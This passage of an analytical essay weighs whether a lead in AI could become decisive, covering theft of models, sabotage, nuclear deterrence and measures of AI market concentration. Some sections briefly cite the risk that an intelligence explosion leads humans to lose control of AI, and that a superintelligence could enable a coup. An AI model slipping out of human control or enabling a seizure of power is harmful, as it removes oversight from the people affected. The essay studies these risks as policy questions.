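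People who expect a decisive race can reply that an intelligence explosion could take the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone else advanced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state or company would hold the advantage. That is a strong reason to avoid an explosion, but it only partly answers the objection, because even if the leader had only a 50% chance of keeping control, its rivals would face that same risk of being dominated.

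Catching up may also be easier than pushing ahead. Each further improvement may take the leader more computing power and data than the last, while a follower can use shortcuts such as distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a competitor's model. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that AI leads disappear within months, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

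Abiri's figure shows that a lead can shrink quickly, but it has limits as a forecast. A percentage gap on a test can close because both systems are nearing the maximum score, and the figure predates the acceleration that METR measured. Secrecy is a better reply to the argument that rivals can copy the leader, because a rival cannot distil a model it cannot query. If AI keeps finding more efficient training methods, a secretive leader might also avoid the rising costs that help followers catch up.

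A rival could still steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand a priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most experts place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

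A thief would need chips to use a stolen model. If the leader has ten times as much computing power, it can run ten times as many copies of the same system and test far more ideas, so it would keep an advantage in hardware even after theft removed its lead in software. The extra hardware might speed up its research by much less than a factor of ten, since extra researchers often have to wait for the same experiments to finish. The US government could try to preserve a hardware lead by restricting chip exports to China, but it has repeatedly loosened its restrictions and now allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips there under certain conditions.

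### Sabotage and nuclear weapons

Katzke and Futerman argue that a leader whose secrets are impossible to steal faces a different danger, because a rival that cannot keep up by spying has more reason to attack. The rival could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. The leader therefore has to protect its secrets to keep its lead, but doing so may provoke a war before it can use that lead.

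Complete secrecy would avoid the dilemma, since rivals wouldn't attack a project they didn't know about. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide one, because rivals could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. They may be too confident, because they have in mind a large state project unlike ordinary commercial AI, and an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company's existing data centres. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with its cooperation, and still said they would not be surprised if the true acceleration were a factor of 1.3 or 3. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less, so its government might miss a real explosion or attack because of one that wasn't happening.

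Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that states would attack readily. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Neither country seems likely to start a war over what looks like harmless software development. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving explosively.

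Sabotage would at best delay superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter one another from building it by threatening to disable any project that tries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that algorithms and chips would keep improving anyway, and would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

Even a very large lead in software may not overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not accept the loss of a major city to do so. The leading country would therefore have to stop practically every warhead. If its rival launched 300 and 99% were stopped, three would still get through.

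Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be able to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. He imagines better sensors and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Those factories would take time to build, and rivals could see them being built. A cyberattack on the enemy's command systems would be quicker and easier to hide, but the attacker could not rehearse it on the real target and would risk losing its own cities if the first attempt failed. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might beat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect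 the leader to succeed.

Before confronting any foreign army, a private lab would also need an advantage over its own government, which can tax it, regulate it or take it over. A lead of a few months over another American company would be nowhere near enough. Katzke and Futerman take the possibility of such an advantage seriously and warn that the few people in control of a superintelligence could find it much easier to stage a coup.

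### The danger of believing in a decisive lead

States that believe in a decisive advantage may behave recklessly even if none exists. Rendall and colleagues warn that a rival may overtake the country that started the race, that the competition may lead to war, and that humans may lose control of the AI. They think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but could feel compelled to start if American leaders insist that a race is under way. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers should not count as independent support.

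Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead makes AI safer because the leader can use part of it to make sure its systems do what people intend. For this to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then pressure or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. It would also have to want to slow down once it was ahead. This is in some tension with the rest of Aschenbrenner's case, because if a few months can decide everything, a leader will find it very hard to give any of them up. In Gan's model, even a commercial prize that only favours arriving early produces a dangerous race.

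### What would change each side's mind

A runaway lead would show up in the gap between labs, not just in the speed of one of them. If AI led most of the research at one lab for a year and other labs still matched each of its new models within a few months, that would be strong evidence against the theory. It would also be evidence against it if evaluators with METR's level of access found the same acceleration at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

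Sceptics should reconsider the catch-up argument if one lab's internal models pulled further ahead of its rivals' over several generations. They should worry more if a rival obtained the leader's methods, or even its model, and still fell behind. Neither result would show that the leader could defeat a nuclear power. Before accepting that, sceptics could reasonably ask for evidence that AI had made a nuclear deterrent vulnerable, for example by reliably tracking submarines that navies had thought were hidden.

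The sceptics' view is easier to test than the believers'. An explosion would contradict it, though sceptics might learn of one lasting a few weeks only after it was over. Believers can explain away any number of close races by saying that the explosion has not started yet. They could fix this by stating in advance what share of research AI must lead before they expect the gap to start widening. If they chose half, and Todd's extrapolation is right, they could start checking in mid-2027.

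## Has the AI market moved towards a single winner?

Some people predict commoditization rather than a single winner, with rival products becoming so interchangeable that they compete mainly on price. A Google researcher made an early version of this argument in *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, a memo that leaked in May 2023. The researcher argued that neither company had a moat, an advantage that keeps competitors out. Hobbyists had got hold of a language model from Meta and, by the researcher's account, were doing things for $100 that Google struggled to do for $10 million. The researcher expected customers to stop paying for restricted models once free ones were about as good.

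### Cheaper models and more sellers

Much of what has happened since fits the memo. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. The OECD also finds that eight developers now have a model that gives the best performance available at its price, up from two developers three years earlier, and that a model holds that position for only a few months.

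Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a far larger fall in prices, about a thousandfold in two years. They tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, while the OECD's index covers language models in general. Models that only match older abilities are now almost free to use, but the best current models are not.

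Customers' bills may not shrink even if token prices fall. Developers pay by the token, a chunk of text usually shorter than a word, and AI agents that work through long tasks use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

Lisk (2026) points out that falling prices are also weak evidence of commoditization, because sellers of quite different products can all cut their prices. In a 2026 version of the study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis give three reasons for the decline: better training methods let smaller models do the same work, better hardware makes models cheaper to run, and sellers compete. Only the third concerns market structure, since even a monopolist usually lowers its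 price when its costs fall.

### Neither a commodity nor a monopoly

A better test is whether buyers treat similar models as substitutes. Demirer and colleagues studied this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, and from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet open models have not displaced closed ones, as they would have if the two were interchangeable. Open models handled about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again by December. The researchers suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers may worry about privacy, support and unfamiliar brands.

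Closed models kept their launch prices for most of the time they were sold, and a new version often launched at the same price as the old one. Open models changed price more often, since any company with enough chips can host them. By late 2025, 14 open models were each hosted by at least ten companies. Even with that many hosts, prices for the same model varied widely, partly because some hosts ran it faster.

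When Anthropic released a new Claude Sonnet, most of the demand came from users of the previous Sonnet. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that, in general, new models rarely draw their users from rival developers. Customers seem to have preferences that outweigh a slightly better score from a rival's model.

The AI market does not look like a monopoly. Anthropic's share of the tokens processed through OpenRouter peaked at 50% in early 2025, and Google passed it by the middle of the year with just over 40%. xAI then took a large share from both after releasing a popular coding model in August. The ten most used models in December 2025 handled about 60% of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Different labs also led in different kinds of work. Much of the demand went to models well below the frontier. A business that needs product descriptions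 translated, for example, has little reason to pay for a model that can do graduate-level physics.

Customers probably switch models less readily than OpenRouter's data suggest, because OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy and its users are disproportionately startups. Azure's customers are more established companies, and they seemed much less inclined to switch. In mid-2025 about half of them used only one model in a given month. Most of the others sent more than 90% of their work to a single model, so they were probably trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work among models.

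The Azure figures are evidence that companies concentrate their work, but not that they are stuck with one lab. The only widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a company that moved from one OpenAI model to another counts as using two. A company that bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft and Anthropic's from Amazon might count as using one.

### Tokens and spending

The mix of models used on OpenRouter changed sharply in 2026. The investor Tunguz found in June that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens attributed to named models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) reports that six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22. Two DeepSeek models alone handled 80 trillion, or 38% of the total. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was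 in the top nine.

Tokens measure how much text models process, and cheap models can process a lot of text without earning much. At a tenth of the closed-model price, 69% of tokens would bring in only about 18% of the money. Actual spending on OpenRouter is also skewed towards closed models. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese article on the same week's data, reports that Claude models took the largest share of spending in most categories of work. For writing code, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending, while DeepSeek's most popular model, which handled 31% of all tokens on the platform, took 5.2%.

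The memo's author was therefore right that cheap open models would spread, but so far wrong that customers would refuse to pay for closed ones. OpenRouter also covers only a small part of the industry, leaving out consumer apps and everything that customers buy directly from the labs or through cloud companies.

### Users and market concentration

Consumers favour a different company. According to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, ChatGPT had 46.4% of AI assistant users in May 2026, Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude had 10.3%. Competition authorities summarize such figures with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all the market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. For the three leading assistants the sum is

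46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026

If no other assistant is bigger than Claude, the remaining 15.6% of users can add at most about 134 points. The total is therefore between 3,026 and 3,160, which makes the market about as concentrated as one with three equal firms and a little more concentrated than one with four.

American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Five equal firms would exceed that level. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission adopted the threshold in 2023, returning to the stricter standard they had used before 2010. The Trump administration kept the guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post. The market for AI assistants is far above the threshold, so a merger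 between two of the leaders would attract close attention. But the threshold is a test for mergers, and a highly concentrated market can still have several strong competitors. ChatGPT is just short of the majority of users that would make this a winner-take-most market.

The market for AI model services has moved a long way from a single winner. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the market's concentration index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The paper labels the latest figure "moderately concentrated", which was correct under the 2010 guidelines, when the cutoff for high concentration was 2,500. Under the current guidelines, the market is still highly concentrated.

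Concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Demirer and colleagues found that translation on OpenRouter had a concentration score of nearly 8,000 in 2025, while programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The platform as a whole scored much lower because no single lab led in all of these fields. A lab could therefore dominate one kind of work without coming close to dominating the industry.

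### Revenue and capability

Anthropic leads in revenue, with $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to OpenAI's $10 billion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). The true gap is probably smaller, because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full. Axios reported in October that counting OpenAI's sales the same way raised its annualized revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion. A similar adjustment would raise OpenAI's third-quarter revenue to roughly $14 billion.

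Pejic also puts Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to language models at 55%, nearly twice OpenAI's. That would make this a winner-take-most market, and Anthropic's share alone would add 3,025 points to the concentration index. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and it misses much of Google's business because Google bundles AI into its office software and cloud services. Still, the figure is far above Claude's share of the consumer market, which is about a tenth of users.

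In November 2026 the leading companies' best models performed almost equally well in capability tests. On November 11 Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 on its Epoch Capabilities Index for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this was a lead of about four months. Six days later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind.

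In 2026, OpenAI led in users, DeepSeek in tokens on OpenRouter and Anthropic in revenue, while Anthropic and OpenAI were about level in capability. A company taking over the whole market should lead on more than one or two of these measures.

### Why turnover can mislead

A lab can stay ahead even if rivals soon match each of its models. Suppose a lab releases a better model every four months, and competitors take four months to match each one. No model leads for more than four months, but the lab always has the best one. Programming use on OpenRouter followed a similar pattern for a while, as the most used model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, all made by Anthropic.

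In coding, the leading model kept changing while Anthropic remained the leading lab. xAI's cheap coding model then took first place, so several successful releases in a row did not protect Anthropic's lead. The OECD also finds turnover among the developers on its frontier as well as among their models. Figures about individual models deserve distrust because a lab can replace its own leading model, but this does not explain the changes of leader between labs.

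Control over access could do more to entrench a leader. The OECD warns that a lab that offers its most capable models only to selected customers could favour large companies in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. For example, a bank with early access could find security flaws in its software before its competitors found theirs, and smaller banks could not get the same access by paying more.

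A lab can also compete with its own customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model while offering its own application, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do with coding tools. Such a company can disadvantage rival applications without raising its price, by giving them worse access than its own application gets. The paper assumes there is only one supplier, so rivals cannot buy from another lab. That assumption is reasonable for a product built around one model's peculiarities, but much less so for one that uses routing software to switch between models.

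### The cost of staying in the race

The number of competitors could also fall because few companies can afford to continue. Demirer and colleagues counted 85 developers with models on OpenRouter by December 2025, but only 10 sold closed models, and that number had not grown since April. Almost all the new entrants offered open models.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that, across models, price rises with training cost to the power 0.432, so a model that cost ten times as much to train sells for only about 2.7 times as much per token. Ignoring running costs, its developer has to sell nearly four times as many tokens to recover its training cost. This favours labs that already have many customers.

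The five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in capital in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, according to figures published by Fortune. Pejic argues that access to capital now decides who can compete. He expects a race between only Anthropic and Google, because Anthropic raised $107 billion from its stock market debut in November and a private placement, while OpenAI is still private and losing far more money.

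That is premature, because OpenAI matched the best public model in the same month and still has the most popular assistant. Pejic's claim that cash often translates "linearly" into better models is also hard to reconcile with Chinese labs staying within months of the frontier. But the financial pressure is real and could force out a competitor whose models were as good as anyone's.

The companies that supply the labs face much less competition. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and three companies had 74% of cloud computing, according to the OECD. These figures are a poor guide to exact shares in 2026, but new chip designs and data centres take years and huge sums to build, and switching chip suppliers is harder than switching models on OpenRouter. Google makes its own chips, runs a cloud service and can put its models in front of people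 through search and Android phones. If any company comes to dominate, it may be by controlling these other parts of the industry rather than by having the best model.

### Interchangeable products, few producers

Commoditization can lead to domination by a few companies, although people often treat the two as opposites. Suppose customers will pay $60 billion more for a generation of models than the models cost to run, and each lab must spend $20 billion to develop its model. If the models are equally good and the labs split the market evenly, three labs break even. A fourth would cut each lab's share to $15 billion, and all of them would lose money. If price competition then shrinks the $60 billion to $40 billion, only two labs can break even.

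Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, separates the two questions and gets four possible futures.

| | Low cost of building a competitive model | High cost of building a competitive model |
|---|---|---|
| **Interchangeable models** | Generic AI: models become like medicines whose patents have expired, and applications earn the profits | Brent Crude AI: a few very rich companies sell nearly identical models, as oil companies sell crude |
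| **Distinct models** | Specialized Frontiers: different developers lead in different fields, helped by data that others lack | Big AI: each generation needs more money, chips and data, and a few companies keep the frontier to themselves |

The market in December 2026 has features of all four. Older abilities look like Generic AI, with many companies hosting the same open models at very low prices. The differences between fields on OpenRouter resemble Specialized Frontiers. At the top, costs are high enough for either Brent Crude AI or Big AI, and which one fits depends on whether customers keep paying extra for the best closed models. So far they have, which favours Big AI.

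Gahntz argues that only the Big AI scenario would justify the valuations of the frontier labs. Anthropic's offering priced the company at about $1.5 trillion, so its investors are betting heavily on that scenario. Even in Big AI, the labs earn the profits of an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. None of Gahntz's scenarios ends with one lab taking the whole market, and the companies that supply chips and computing power do well in all of them.
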